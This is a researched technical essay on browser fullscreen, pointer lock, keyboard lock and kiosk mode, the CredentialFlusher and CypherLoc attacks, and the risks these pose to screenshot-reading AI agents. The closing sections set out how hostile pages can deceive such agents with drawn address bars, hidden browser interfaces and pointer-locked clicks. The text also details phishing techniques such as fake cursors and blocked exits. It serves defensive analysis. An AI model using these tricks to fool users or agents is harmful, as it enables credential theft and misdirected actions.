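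Another browser maker treated a missing notice as serious. Enginsight's *CVE-2025-13132* describes a flaw that let a site enter fullscreen after a click without any notice, so a malicious site could draw a fake address bar and mislead people about which site they were on. The severity score of 7.4 out of 10, which counts as high, came from an organisation listed as BCNY, apparently The Browser Company of New York, which makes the browsers Arc and Dia.

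Chromium's *Chrome Fullscreen Security FAQ* states Google's position that a partly covered notice is not a security issue and a completely hidden one is low severity at most. The developers argue that fullscreen is inherently risky because the site controls every pixel, and that bugs which hide the notice add little to that risk because malicious sites already deceive people in fullscreen without them. They add that fixing one bug would leave the same attack possible by other means, and that users would still see from the animation that something had changed. They preferred to spend their effort on improving the notice for everyone.

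Verdi had made much the same argument inside Mozilla in 2015. Flash, the browser plug-in that once ran most web video, had offered fullscreen for years, and he believed that nobody used it for this kind of attack and that attackers had simpler ways to fool people than drawing a whole desktop. SquareX's claim to have seen several such attacks by 2025 weakens the argument that attackers don't use fullscreen this way, but it supports Google's point if those attacks succeeded while the notice was visible.

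Which rating is better depends on how many people the notice protects. If almost everyone ignores it, hiding it changes little and Google's rating is sensible. If it alerts even one person in five, a page that can hide it will fool noticeably more people, and Mozilla's rating is closer to right. Neither side gives a figure for the notice's effect, and Google's FAQ also has no measurements to support its claim that malicious sites manage without such bugs.

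Chromium's source code is harder to reconcile with the FAQ. The comment that defends the lack of a confirmation also calls the notice "the only defense that Chromium can provide" against phishing in fullscreen. This is why the code places the notice above every other window, at a level reserved for security surfaces. According to the comment, pages on some platforms can still cover the notice by triggering elements that Chromium doesn't fully control.

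Chromium's developers had already worked to prevent this. Drissman (2017), in *If a page shows a popup, end fullscreen*, rewrote the code that makes Chrome leave fullscreen when a page opens a pop-up window, because a page could defeat the earlier version by getting the timing right. Drissman (2018), in *If a dialog is shown, drop fullscreen*, did the same for dialogs. Akhgari had proposed such a rule for Firefox to replace the repeated notice, but Veditz doubted that anyone could think of every case.

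Google hasn't rated every fullscreen fault as low. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-12444 chromium-browser* (2025) lists an error in Chrome's fullscreen interface as low. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-5882* describes another, which let an attacker use a crafted page to imitate the browser's interface. Chromium rated it as medium and fixed it in Chrome 147. The entries don't specify whether either fault hid the notice, so the second may be a different sort of error from those in the FAQ.

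### What Chrome has changed

The FAQ points to issue 391919449 for progress on a better notice. A file from 2025 in Chromium's code defines two changes that fit that plan, though the code doesn't mention the issue. Chromium describes one as giving the notice an opaque background and the other as showing the domain of the site that has gone fullscreen. Both are on by default.

The opaque background should make the text easier to read, whatever the page puts behind it, and people can check the domain. Chrome's notice used to include instructions for leaving fullscreen but not the domain of the site that had taken the screen, one of the differences from Firefox that SquareX described in May 2025. Chrome leaves out the "https" prefix, and it omits the domain if the page has no ordinary origin, as in some restricted frames.

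In SquareX's example, a victim who clicked "Log in" on the fake Figma site would now have about four seconds to read the attacker's domain in Chrome's notice, above a page that appears to belong to Figma. This would be the first time in the attack that Chrome showed anything inconsistent with the fake page. The domain might not look alarming, because the attacker could host the page with a large cloud provider, and the notice would then show that provider's address. The victim would also have to know that a fullscreen notice is a reason to check the address.

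These improvements weaken the argument for the low rating. Google reasoned that the notice did too little for its absence to matter much, but a more useful notice is also more valuable for an attacker to hide. The improvements don't help against a page that enters fullscreen without hiding the notice and fakes the exit a few minutes later, since by then Chrome has already shown the domain of a site that the viewer chose to visit.

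## Pointer lock, keyboard lock and the Escape key

Someone who suspects that the address bar on a fullscreen page is fake can move the mouse up to it, or press Escape and see whether the window changes. A page can interfere with the first test by using pointer lock to hide the real cursor and draw another, and with the second by using keyboard lock to receive the Escape key. Browsers offer both features because games and remote-desktop sites need them, but only under certain conditions.

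### What happens when a page locks the pointer

Two Google engineers edit W3C's *Pointer Lock 2.0* (2026), the current draft of the specification. Its main example is a first-person game, in which moving the mouse turns the player's view. With an ordinary cursor, the view would stop turning when the cursor reached the edge of the screen.

A page requests pointer lock by calling `requestPointerLock()` on one of its elements. If the browser grants the request, it records the cursor's position, hides the cursor, and sends all mouse movements, clicks and wheel turns to that element. It stops sending events that only make sense with a cursor, such as the one fired when the mouse moves over a button. The browser also keeps its window in focus whatever the user does with the mouse, so clicking can't bring another program to the front.

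An ordinary mouse event includes the cursor's position on the screen. While the pointer is locked, that position stays at the value it had when the lock began, but `movementX` and `movementY` still give the distance the mouse has moved since the last movement event. If a user moves the mouse 12 pixels to the right from position 400, an ordinary page receives a position of 412 and a movement of 12, while a page that has locked the pointer receives a position of 400 and the same movement. The screen edge doesn't limit movement during the lock, so a user can keep moving the mouse to the right and the page will keep receiving movement.

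Pointer lock continues after the user lets go of the mouse button, unlike the older mouse capture function, which covers a single drag. It doesn't depend on fullscreen either, because W3C wants games on portal sites to be able to lock the pointer in an ordinary window. In that case, the real address bar stays in view, but the user can't move the cursor to it until the lock ends. The cursor then reappears where it was when the lock began.

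### A cursor that the page draws

W3C's draft includes a short script for a game with its own cursor, for example one that can't leave the playing area. The page draws an arrow, adds the movement reported by each mouse event to the arrow's stored position, and redraws it. When the user clicks, the browser delivers a click with the old, frozen coordinates, so the script finds the element under the drawn arrow and sends it a script-generated click.

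A drawn arrow that exactly follows the reported movement can feel like the real one, because by default that movement matches how the system cursor would have moved, including the user's acceleration settings. But the page has to guess what the arrow should look like, so someone with an unusually large or colourful cursor might see it change.

A fake browser window also works with the real cursor, but a drawn cursor lets the page control where the user can go. If the page has locked the pointer, the real cursor never reaches the top of the screen, so the user can move the drawn cursor onto a fake address bar without making Chrome's round exit button appear.

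In February 2025 a developer posting as "Web Master" wanted to do something close to this for the sake of a site's appearance. The developer was replying to Xu's *PSA* (2024), an announcement to Chromium's developers about permission prompts, and wanted to lock the cursor just before it touched the top of the page and release it when the user moved back down. The developer objected that existing pointer lock makes Chrome display a message about pressing Escape. A site can't turn that message off, so an attacker would have to worry about it too.

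A cursor that the page draws during pointer lock can't press another site's buttons, because one element receives every click and none reaches a frame from a different site. Clicks that the page's script generates don't count as user activation, and W3C warns that a browser might not treat them like real clicks.

A page may be able to get around this by using the rule about where the real cursor reappears. It could lock the pointer, place another site's button under the recorded position, and draw a fake cursor elsewhere with an invitation to double-click. On the first click, the script would release the lock and the real cursor would return to the recorded position, so the second click could land on the other site's button. W3C's exit steps permit this sequence, but whether it works depends on how fast the browser restores the cursor and whether the other site allows pages to embed it.

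In an early draft, written when pointer lock was still called "mouse lock", browsers were not supposed to treat clicks during a lock as user gestures, so that a page couldn't redirect those clicks to another site. On the mailing list of WebKit, the open-source engine behind Safari, Alexey Proskuryakov asked what attack this would prevent. He thought the main danger was that users would believe they were on a different site and type a password there. He considered an unwanted pop-up minor if malicious code could already draw anything and control the mouse.

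Screenshot agents face another risk because they request clicks at pixel coordinates. Once a page locks the pointer, those coordinates no longer determine what a click does. An agent might aim at a close button in its screenshot, while the page's script treats the click as landing wherever the page has drawn its arrow.

### Limits on pointer lock

Like fullscreen, pointer lock requires a recent click or key press (a "user activation"). A fullscreen request uses up the activation, but W3C's steps for pointer lock only check for it, so a script that requests pointer lock first and fullscreen second can get both from a single click. The pointer stays locked when the page goes fullscreen, since W3C forbids browsers from releasing it merely because fullscreen has started.

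If a page ended an earlier pointer lock itself, it can lock the pointer again without a new click. This suits a game that frees the cursor while the player uses a menu. W3C also describes a lobby where players wait with ordinary cursors until a timer starts the match, and says that ideally the game could then lock the pointer without a click.

The rule is stricter if the user ended the lock. According to W3C (2016), an earlier version of the specification, the page must then receive a new click or key press before it can lock the pointer again. Otherwise, a page could request the lock constantly and the user could never leave. Scheib (2020), who wrote the original specification, replied to a report of such behaviour that pressing Escape doesn't count as a gesture, so the page can't use it to lock the pointer again. He added that if a page locks and releases the pointer rapidly, the browser's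 instructions for leaving should remain visible.

Chrome may delay a page from locking the pointer again after the user presses Escape. In *Pointerlock issues*, a thread on the forum for the 3D graphics library Babylon.js, a developer found that Chrome didn't always restore the lock after Escape, and a reply put the wait at about two seconds. Firefox didn't have the problem. These reports come from users of one library, and the thread doesn't cite any Chrome documentation.

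These rules protect the user only until the next click. Someone who presses Escape and then clicks anything in the page, including a picture of a close button, gives the page the gesture it needs.

Some limits don't depend on the user noticing anything. The browser refuses pointer lock requests from a page whose window isn't in focus, and from a frame that the embedding site has restricted with a sandbox, a list of things the frame may not do. It must release the pointer if the user switches to another tab or program, or if the page removes the element that holds the lock. A proposal in an open issue would close a gap in the draft by preventing hidden pages from requesting the lock and making them lose it if they already have it.

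W3C also requires an exit gesture that always works and expects browsers to tell users about it. Each browser maker decides how.

### What one press of Escape ends

All the desktop browsers Pieters knows of use Escape to leave fullscreen. Web pages also use the key, for example to close a dialog box, but the WHATWG standard gives leaving fullscreen priority. As a result, according to Chrome for Developers' *Better full screen mode with the Keyboard Lock API*, people playing web games press Escape to dismiss a dialog in the game and find that they have left fullscreen.

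Because of this priority, a single press of Escape normally exposes a fake window. It may not if the page has locked the keyboard, because the page then receives the key and can close its own dialog in response. A real system dialog in front of the page can also take the key. A dialog that disappears after one press therefore doesn't prove that the window around it is genuine.

Fullscreen and pointer lock are separate states, so Escape could have needed one press for each. In WebKit, *One esc to exit fullscreen and pointer lock* (Jones, 2016) made a single press end both. Cáceres (2023), reviewing a change to the pointer lock specification, wanted leaving fullscreen to always free the pointer. The current draft doesn't go that far. If Escape ends both, the pointer must come back, but if the page's own script ends fullscreen, the browser can leave the pointer locked unless the user needs it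 to operate the browser's interface.

Browsers also end fullscreen without the user pressing Escape, for instance when the user changes tabs or, in Chrome, when a page opens a pop-up window or a dialog. According to WebKit's release notes for Safari 26.4, Safari on iOS ends fullscreen if someone detaches a hardware keyboard.

Exits triggered by pop-ups protect people and agents equally, because they don't depend on anyone noticing a change. An attacker can avoid triggering an exit by drawing fake pop-ups and dialogs in the page instead of opening real ones. The fakes look the same in a screenshot.

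### Keyboard lock in Chrome

In 2017, the developer Florian Bösch pointed out on a W3C mailing list that Escape opens a menu in many games. Scheib told him that a keyboard lock, then still a proposal, would let games use short taps of the key, while holding it down would force an exit. Chrome has supported this design since version 68, released in 2018, and Edge since version 79.

A page calls `navigator.keyboard.lock()` with a list of keys to capture, or with no list to capture every key it can. Asking for W also captures Ctrl+W, which normally closes a tab. Only the outermost page can make the call, so an embedded advert can't. WICG's draft doesn't require a click or the user's permission for the call. The lock takes effect only while the page is fullscreen at its own request, which requires a click. It has no effect if the user went fullscreen with F11.

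To capture keys such as Alt+Tab, which the operating system normally handles, the browser registers a system handler that receives each key press first. If the page is in fullscreen and the key is on its list, the browser sends the key straight to the page without responding to it. For Escape, the browser may show a message telling the user to hold the key, and if the user holds it for two seconds, the browser ends both fullscreen and any pointer lock.

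WICG acknowledges that without this exception a page could combine fullscreen, pointer lock and keyboard lock to stop the user from leaving. The draft therefore requires a way to exit even if the page has asked for every key. Chrome for Developers' *Capture Keys with the Keyboard Lock API* describes the same two-second hold in Chrome.

Keyboard lock also makes the faked exit more convincing. When the user presses Escape, the page receives the keypress and fullscreen continues. The page can then shrink its video and draw a fake address bar. The user sees what looks like an ordinary window, so there seems to be no reason to press Escape again.

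The entry notice is supposed to prevent this misunderstanding. If a page has captured Escape, WICG says the notice should include an instruction to press and hold the key. If a page locks the keyboard after entering fullscreen, the user may see more than one message. WICG recommends locking it first to avoid this, but a dishonest page might benefit from the confusion.

### The keyboardLock option in Safari and Firefox

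Safari and Firefox have adopted a different design, which is now part of WHATWG's Fullscreen standard. The page requests the lock by adding the option `keyboardLock: "browser"` to its fullscreen request, and the browser, rather than the page, decides which keys to hand over. The lock ends when fullscreen ends.

WebKit announced support for the option in Safari 26.4 in March 2026. Vandolder's *Intent to prototype & ship* (2026) announced Mozilla's plan on 17 April and described Mozilla as "negative" on Chrome's older design. The option arrived in Firefox 151 (MDN, *Firefox 151 release notes for developers (Stable)*), released on 19 May (Mozilla, *Firefox 151 release notes for enterprise admins*, 2026). Google isn't adopting it for now. Jägenstedt (2026), the Google employee who edits the Fullscreen standard, reported no interest in implementing the option, though he thought it might later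 be possible to define it in terms of Chrome's function.

| | Chrome | Safari 26.4 | Firefox 151 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a page asks | `navigator.keyboard.lock()` | Option in the fullscreen request | Option in the fullscreen request |
| Who chooses the keys | The page, within the system's limits | The browser | The browser |
| One press of Escape | Goes to the page | Ends fullscreen unless the page cancels it | Goes to the page |
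| Hold needed, as documented | 2 seconds | 1.5 seconds | A long press |
| Hold needed, as Pieters measured it | 1.5 seconds | 0.5 seconds | Not measured |

In Pieters's tests, Chrome and Safari both required shorter holds than their makers' documentation states. He was one developer testing in April 2026, and he gives no details of the computers he used. To be sure of leaving fullscreen, a person should hold Escape for longer than two seconds. Software can also hold the key, and an automated test in Mozilla's source code does so for five seconds by sending repeated key presses.

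In Firefox, setting the option is enough to keep the page in fullscreen when the user presses Escape. In Safari, the page's script must also cancel the browser's normal response to each press, or fullscreen ends. A legitimate game could lose fullscreen in Safari through a programming mistake, but an attacker would include the extra line of code, so the difference offers little protection.

In *Align fullscreen keyboard lock implementation with the spec*, Pieters (2026) reported to WebKit two more ways Safari differs from the standard. Safari records the lock for the whole document, while the standard requires recording it for each fullscreen element, so Safari can apply the wrong rule when a page puts one fullscreen element on top of another and only one of them has the lock. Safari also fails to update the lock when a page repeats the request for the same element with a different setting.

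The new design also applies to embedded frames. Under WHATWG's steps, a frame that has permission for fullscreen needs no further permission to lock the keyboard. Mozilla tests that the lock works in a frame from another site, and fixed a failure of that test for Firefox 152. A site that grants fullscreen to a video player or an advert in Firefox may therefore also let it take over the Escape key. Chrome's design allows only the outermost page to do this.

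### Which keys a page can't capture

Neither design can capture Ctrl+Alt+Del on Windows, because Windows doesn't let applications override it. WICG lists Alt+Tab, which switches to another program, among the keys a site might need, while WHATWG gives it as an example of a key a page shouldn't be able to lock. Willee (2026), preparing to document the new option, quoted a tester who found that Chromium passes both Alt+Tab and Ctrl+W to the page, while Firefox 151 doesn't.

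Switching to another program normally forces the browser to release a locked pointer. In Chrome, a page that has captured Alt+Tab can block that way out, leaving the user with Ctrl+Alt+Del or a long press of Escape.

Firefox never lets a page block F11 or, on a Mac, Command+Control+F, because those shortcuts leave fullscreen. If the user presses Escape three times in quick succession or holds it down, Firefox also displays a warning to press and hold the key.

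This warning fixes a weakness of the entry notice, which may have disappeared long before anyone needs it. Willee recalled missing the notice when fullscreen was new and being stuck in the browser for a couple of weeks, pressing keys at random. He suggested that repeated taps of Escape should bring the notice back, which Vandolder had described Firefox doing six days earlier. The warning helps people who keep pressing Escape because nothing happened, but if a page answers the first press with a convincing fake exit, they may have no reason to press again. A screenshot agent might also wait for a new image between presses, which could be too slow to trigger the warning.

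The new option changes less for other keys than its name suggests. A comment that Jägenstedt quoted in May 2026 pointed out that Safari and Chrome already let fullscreen pages take over browser shortcuts without keyboard lock. A page imitating a browser may therefore be able to open a fake tab when the user presses the usual shortcut. In February, Rosylight (2026) wondered whether the option needed to do more than change Escape and, if not, whether "keyboard lock" was the right name.

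WHATWG has left most of these choices to the browsers. Pieters argued in April that each browser should decide which keys it reserves. The standard says that browsers should clearly tell users when a lock is active, should give them a simple way to override it, and may offer a setting to ignore it. Firefox's `dom.fullscreen.keyboard_lock.enabled` preference controls the feature. The standard doesn't require a long press of Escape as the way to exit. Willee would have preferred a fixed rule, partly so that people who switch browsers wouldn't have to learn a new way to exit.

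### Whether one press should free the pointer

The two kinds of lock conflict over Escape. The pointer lock specification recommends it as the key for releasing the pointer, while a keyboard lock is meant to send it to the page. Pieters (2026) raised the problem with W3C on 24 April. He thought a keyboard lock should prevent a single press from releasing the pointer, because a player who opens and closes a game's menu with Escape would otherwise keep losing control of the view. Rosylight (2026) suggested releasing the pointer when fullscreen ends.

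Ahmed (2026), one of the specification's editors, remembered an example outside games, a drawing program that locked the pointer over its canvas and kept its tools at the side of the screen. Users had to free the pointer to reach the tools, and might want to do so without leaving fullscreen. He still supported a long press whenever a keyboard lock is active. Scheib (2026) agreed that the keyboard lock should take precedence.

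On 19 May Pieters (2026) described two possible rules. Under one, a single press would still free the pointer unless the page cancelled the press. Under the other, the user could free the pointer only with a long press, but the page could release it sooner with its own script. Ahmed (2026) preferred the long press because it seemed to match how the Fullscreen standard treats Escape.

Mozilla had already chosen the long press. Firefox 151, released the same day, keeps the pointer locked after a single press of Escape if the page has a keyboard lock. Vandolder noted that Safari had not implemented this. WICG's draft has the same result as Firefox, because a captured Escape goes to the page and skips the browser's normal response.

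The choice makes little difference against a determined attacker, who would cancel the key press if the standard allowed it. It matters more for an ordinary page with a careless script. Freeing the pointer by default would give users their cursor back after one press, while a long press requires them to have read and remembered the notice. However, a long press would give all three browsers one gesture that ends fullscreen, the keyboard lock and the pointer lock together.

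### Chrome's permission prompt

Firefox once required a page to get the user's permission before locking the pointer outside fullscreen. A developer in a Mozilla bug report argued for dropping this requirement, because even people who had granted permission permanently needed an extra click before the lock took effect. Chrome had already dropped its own requirement, and the developer saw no security problem as long as the browser clearly explained how to get the pointer back.

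Google reversed its position in September 2024. Xu announced that Chrome would show a prompt when a site asked to lock the keyboard, the pointer or both, and would remember the user's answer. The change was meant to make it harder for malicious sites to stop people from leaving. These include tech-support scams, which typically claim that the computer has a serious fault and urge the visitor to call a number. Chrome explained how to end a lock only after the user agreed, in a separate message.

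Chrome 131 introduced the prompt, which caused problems for games. On 20 December Raf Mertens of CrazyGames, a site that hosts web games, reported that some players chose "never allow" and the site could not ask them again. Players who chose "allow this time" in one shooting game saw the prompt again every second or so, because the game kept releasing the pointer and requesting it. Many games were unplayable without the lock. Another developer suspected that the prompt caused a bug that permanently lowered the sound volume.

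Xu replied the same day, saying that Google had noticed the problems and planned to withdraw the feature, starting by the end of the week. In January 2025 Xu removed pointer lock from the plan because sites weren't abusing it as heavily as keyboard lock. The prompt would return for keyboard lock alone, after an experiment to see whether more people granted permission and fewer legitimate sites suffered. Xu gave no figures for the abuse of either function. A low rate of abuse is a good reason not to interrupt every game with a prompt, but it doesn't show how well a drawn cursor would deceive someone if attackers began to use one.

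On 3 March 2025 Stefan Benicke, a developer following the thread, found a new prompt in a test version of Chrome 135 that asked for permission to "override some keys on your keyboard, like Esc". He thought it was clearer than the earlier wording, but doubted that ordinary users would understand why a site needed those keys, that the change applied only in fullscreen, or that they could still leave with Escape.

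Google's public documentation doesn't reflect the change of plan. *The Keyboard Lock and the Pointer Lock APIs require permission* (Steiner, 2024), last updated in November 2025, still says that both functions need permission from Chrome 131 onwards. The Chinese translation, *键盘锁定 API 和 Pointer Lock API 需要从 Chrome 131 获得权限* (Chrome for Developers, 2024), has the same text and was last updated in March 2026. Xu's announcement is more specific about pointer lock and came from the person responsible for the feature, so Chrome probably no longer asks before locking the pointer. The evidence for keyboard lock is weaker, because Benicke's report shows that Google was testing the prompt but not that it reached the ordinary version of Chrome.

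Site developers can check this for a particular copy of Chrome by running a short query from Steiner's page, which returns the permission's current state. If the keyboard prompt appears and the user declines it, the site's request for the keys fails, and a single press of Escape should still end fullscreen.

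## Kiosk mode: a browser started without its own interface

The required click, the entry notice and the Escape key apply when a page asks for the whole screen. In kiosk mode the browser fills the screen from the start, so the page doesn't have to ask. Kiosk mode suits a computer with only one job. Mozilla lists libraries, vending machines and public transport as typical uses, and organisations also use it for shop displays, exams and staff time clocks.

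### How to switch it on

On an ordinary Windows computer, the start-up option for kiosk mode differs slightly between browsers. Infor's *Google Chrome Kiosk mode configuration*, a guide to setting up a staff time clock, gives the Chrome command as `chrome.exe --kiosk` followed by the address to open. Firefox uses `firefox.exe -kiosk`. For Edge, Microsoft documents `msedge.exe --kiosk`, with a further option, `--edge-kiosk-type`, that selects signage or public browsing. The touch-screen maker Elo tells its customers to put Chrome's option into a desktop shortcut, so people who later open the browser that way may never see the command.

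Infor tells administrators to close Chrome before starting it in kiosk mode, because otherwise it won't enter that mode. A web page runs inside a browser that has already started, so it can't turn kiosk mode on. Another program on the same computer can, by closing the browser and restarting it with the kiosk option.

An organisation can also set up kiosk mode in the device's own settings. On Windows, a feature called Assigned Access signs in to a special account and opens one program. In the example in Microsoft's *Quickstart*, that program is Edge with the kiosk option, a fixed address and an idle limit of two minutes. On ChromeOS, the system on Google's Chromebooks, an administrator can restrict the whole device to one app. Google's *Kiosk Apps* says the app's developers can use "every pixel of the screen".

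Kiosk mode starts without a click on a page, so the browser has no user activation to check and shows no entry notice. In *Lock down web browsing using Kiosk Mode*, Eric Lawrence writes that a browser running a public display should avoid any prompt, tip or hint that someone would have to dismiss, because the machine may have no mouse or keyboard. On an airport departure board, for example, a message about pressing Escape would stay on the screen until a technician came to dismiss it.

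Firefox's kiosk mode also hides things that a careful user might check. It doesn't show a link's destination on hover, and the right-click menu doesn't work. On a Mac, the system menu remains available because Apple doesn't let Firefox turn it off.

### The ways out that remain

Escape doesn't exit kiosk mode, because it only ends fullscreen that a page requested, and kiosk mode is set when the browser starts. If a video on the kiosk's page goes fullscreen, Escape should end the video's fullscreen but leave the browser in kiosk mode. F11 doesn't exit kiosk mode in Edge or Firefox either. Other ways out depend on how the owner set up the machine.

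| Set-up | Documented way out |
|---|---|
| Chrome started with `--kiosk` on Windows | Alt+F4, which needs a keyboard |
| Firefox started with `-kiosk` | None named; Mozilla expects the owner to restrict Ctrl and Alt |
| Edge under Assigned Access | A key sequence that the administrator chooses, such as Ctrl+A |
| Single-app kiosk on ChromeOS | Only an exit button, if the app's developer provides one |

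Alt+F4, the Windows shortcut for closing a program, shuts Chrome down rather than returning it to an ordinary window. Mozilla's advice about Ctrl and Alt implies that shortcuts using those keys may still work in Firefox unless the owner disables them. A Windows keyboard filter can block a particular shortcut in Edge, but according to Lawrence it then blocks that shortcut in every program on the computer.

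Skilled users can often get out by other routes. Lawrence recalls a speaker at a 2008 security conference who broke out of about two dozen kiosk products, each in under two minutes. A common route is the Windows dialog for choosing a file, which opens when someone presses Ctrl+O or a page's upload button. From there a user can browse the computer's files and start programs. Administrators can turn the dialog off in Edge, but then nobody can upload a file.

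Such exits are a problem for the kiosk's owner, but they are little help to someone whose own computer unexpectedly enters kiosk mode, because that person would have to know the right shortcut and be calm enough to try it.

### The credential flusher

In September 2024, malware researchers at OALABS described a "credential flusher", a program that uses kiosk mode against the user. It runs on a computer that is already infected and doesn't steal anything itself.

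The attack begins with Amadey, a loader, which is malware that installs other malware. The victim may get it from a phishing email or a download on a compromised site, according to the security writer Salvatore Lombardo. Amadey then installs StealC, which steals stored passwords, and the flusher, a script written in the Windows automation language AutoIt. According to CyberInsider's *New AutoIt Malware Forces Users to Surrender Credentials in Kiosk Mode*, the script looks for Chrome, Edge or Brave and uses the one it finds to open a Google login page in kiosk mode. The attacker could change the address to any other service's.

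The script also ignores the Escape and F11 keys. IT Brew's *Hackers are tapping a new technique to trick Chrome users* (2024) quotes OALABS as saying that the tactic "annoys the victim into entering their credentials in an attempt to close the window". Once the browser has saved the password, StealC can collect it.

The login page is Google's own. Lombardo describes it as the legitimate sign-in page, while SC Media describes an address for replacing a Google password. Both could be right if that address asks the user to sign in first. Either way, the address bar would show the right domain if the victim could see it, and software that read the current address from the browser would get the correct one. A login page that nobody asked for and that the user can't leave is the sign of an attack.

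The method depends on the victim letting the browser save the password. IT Brew and CyberInsider omit this step and describe the password as going into the browser's store once the victim enters it. Lombardo writes that the attackers hope the victim will agree when the browser offers to save it. If the victim declines, StealC won't find the new password there. The method may also work less well in Edge, whose kiosk option opens a private window by default, unless the script overrides that setting.

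A victim who declines to save the password still isn't safe. Microsoft's *StealC and Amadey* (2026) lists browser cookies among the things StealC takes, and an attacker who has a session cookie may be able to get past multi-factor authentication, which requires something besides a password to log in. Al Carchrie of Cado Security recommended multi-factor authentication in an interview with IT Brew, and it would help against an attacker who has only the password.

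Chrome and related browsers encrypt saved passwords and try to ensure that only the browser can decrypt them. According to Microsoft, StealC gets around this by starting another process in a suspended state, writing its own code into that process's memory and letting the code run there. The injected code decrypts the data and writes the result to a temporary file, which StealC reads and deletes. The flusher acts earlier, adding to the browser's store a password that the victim may never have saved.

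A victim may be able to leave the kiosk window with Ctrl+Shift+Esc, Alt+Tab or Ctrl+Alt+Delete, according to SC Media, which also suggests stopping Chrome from a command prompt or, failing that, forcing the computer to restart. Published accounts name only Escape and F11 as blocked keys, so Alt+F4 may work too. But leaving the window doesn't remove StealC or Amadey, and the script could start the browser again.

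TechRadar's *An annoying new kind of malware locks your browser* said there were no clear statistics on how many people gave in to the tactic. SonicWall's *AutoIT Bot Targets Gmail Accounts First* describes another AutoIt program that opens Google's sign-in page in Edge, Chrome and Firefox. That program had functions for recording keystrokes and blocking the user's input, but SonicWall didn't see the keystroke recording run in its tests. SonicWall doesn't mention kiosk mode, and the program may be related to the flusher or may just have a similar target.

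### Cases from 2025 and 2026

CredentialFlusher outlasted its first campaign and remained in circulation for 18 months. abuse.ch's *MalwareBazaar Database*, a public collection of malware samples, holds 1,213 files labelled CredentialFlusher, the first added in late September 2024 and the most recent on 22 March 2026. Criminals can produce many slightly different copies of one program, so the number of files doesn't show how many people it reached.

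On 24 June 2026 Microsoft, working with Europol and companies in the industry, announced that it had identified more than 200 domains and network addresses and disrupted the servers behind StealC and Amadey. That should hamper attacks that use these two programs, but criminals can rent another loader to deliver the flusher and another stealer to read the browser's store.

Attackers have since found ways to trap a user without kiosk mode. The Hacker News' *New ClickLock macOS Stealer Kills Apps Every 210ms* (2026) describes Mac malware that first asks for the login password in a fake system dialog. If the victim cancels, the malware waits until the next login, then shuts down the Finder, the Dock, the main browsers and other programs every 210 milliseconds for up to 83 hours, leaving the victim only a password box to use. It also shuts down Terminal and Activity Monitor, which a knowledgeable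 user would use to stop it.

ClickLock also has a stage that closely resembles the flusher. It requests the key that protects Chrome's saved passwords, which makes macOS show a real permission prompt, and it keeps closing the victim's programs until the victim approves. Like Google's login page, the prompt is genuine, and the malware around it pressures the victim. The security company Group-IB counted at least 100 targets in 33 countries between May and July 2026, far fewer than for ordinary web scams.

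Web pages can't start kiosk mode, but they can go fullscreen instead. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn CypherLoc Scareware Has Targeted Millions of Users*, the security company Barracuda had seen about 2.8 million attacks since the start of 2026 that used a web page called CypherLoc. The page goes fullscreen, hides the cursor, covers the screen with warnings and shows a phone number answered by people posing as Microsoft support staff. If the victim tries to regain control, the page locks the screen again. Browsers require a new click or key press before the page can return to fullscreen, but a panicking victim is likely to make one.

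CypherLoc needs only a link in an email, while the flusher needs malware on the computer. But the flusher is harder to escape, because the browser treats kiosk mode as the computer owner's choice and doesn't offer the victim a way to exit.

### Agents' browsers without an address bar

People who run screenshot agents have their own reasons to hide the browser's interface, but it is unclear how many use kiosk mode to do it. Mozilla's guide covers machines that the public uses, and Lawrence considers displays that nobody touches and public terminals whose users may be hostile. An agent's browser fits none of these cases, because the agent works for the machine's operator and the danger comes from the sites it visits.

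A harness that captures the full display, as Anthropic's documentation describes, includes an ordinary browser window's address bar in its screenshots. An operator can keep the bar out by starting the browser in kiosk mode or by having the harness capture only the page, which common browser automation software can do. Capturing only the page would also leave out the entry notice, because the browser draws it.

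Kiosk mode is attractive for agents mainly because it gives the page more space. If an agent's screen is 800 pixels high and the tabs and address bar take up 80, hiding them increases the height available to the page from 720 pixels to 800, or 11%, so the agent sees more of each page and scrolls less. Kiosk mode also removes controls the agent could click by mistake, such as the button that closes the window. If the browser avoids prompts, the agent spends fewer steps dismissing them. If the operator also opens a private window, as Mozilla recommends for kiosks, Firefox clears the history and form data between sessions, so every task starts from the same state.

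An agent that works on one known site, such as a company's own booking system, does get these benefits. Lawrence advises kiosk owners to block all addresses and then allow only the ones they need. The missing address bar then matters little, because the browser can't reach a hostile site.

An agent that searches the open web doesn't meet those conditions. If it runs in kiosk mode and follows a link to a hostile site, the attacker doesn't need the click that Feross Aboukhadijeh's fake bank needed, and there is no visible switch to fullscreen that might reveal the attack.

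When an agent works from screenshots of a browser in a kiosk mode that hides the address bar, a missing address bar isn't a warning sign, because it is missing from every screenshot. Pressing Escape doesn't help the agent detect a fake page either, because the browser stays in kiosk mode whether the page is genuine or fake. If an address bar does appear, the page must have drawn it, but the model can conclude this only if the harness has told it how the browser was started. A fake login page doesn't need to draw an address bar, because the agent doesn't expect to see one.

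Edge's public-browsing kiosk type keeps a read-only address bar. The bar takes up a strip of the screen, but it shows the real domain in screenshots as long as the harness captures the whole display and no page has gone fullscreen.

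## What a screenshot-reading agent sees and remembers

Edge's read-only address bar helps an agent only if the screenshot sent to the model includes it. The harness determines this, along with how soon after an action it takes the screenshot, how long the screenshot stays in the model's input and which keys the model can press. The main AI companies' guides for harness developers leave many of these choices open, but their sample code and recommended settings suggest what an ordinary agent gets.

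### The whole desktop or only the page

Anthropic's computer use tool captures the full display, so its screenshots include the taskbar, the window frame and the browser's interface. The example environment is a small Linux desktop with a panel and Firefox, running on a virtual screen. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* describes a second tool, which captures only the viewport.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, lets the developer choose what the screenshot shows. Its first browser sample captures only the page, at 1,024 by 768 pixels, using Playwright, a library that controls browsers from a program. Its desktop sample captures the whole screen using PyAutoGUI, a Python library that operates the mouse and keyboard. The sample in Google's *Computer Use*, a guide to two preview models, also uses Playwright and captures only the page.

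A screenshot of only the page leaves out everything the browser itself draws, so the entry notice, permission prompts and Firefox's warning to hold Escape would be missing. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) describes a failure with the same cause. Some dropdown menus belong to the operating system and fall outside the captured area, so the model seems to be failing at the task when it actually can't see the menu.

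Page-only capture also makes an attacker's job easier. Fullscreen helps deceive a person because it covers the real address bar, but a page-only screenshot never includes that bar. A page in an ordinary window can therefore fill the whole screenshot with a fake browser, without needing a click or triggering the browser's fullscreen notice. As in kiosk mode, a model told that its screenshots show only the page can treat any address bar in them as fake.

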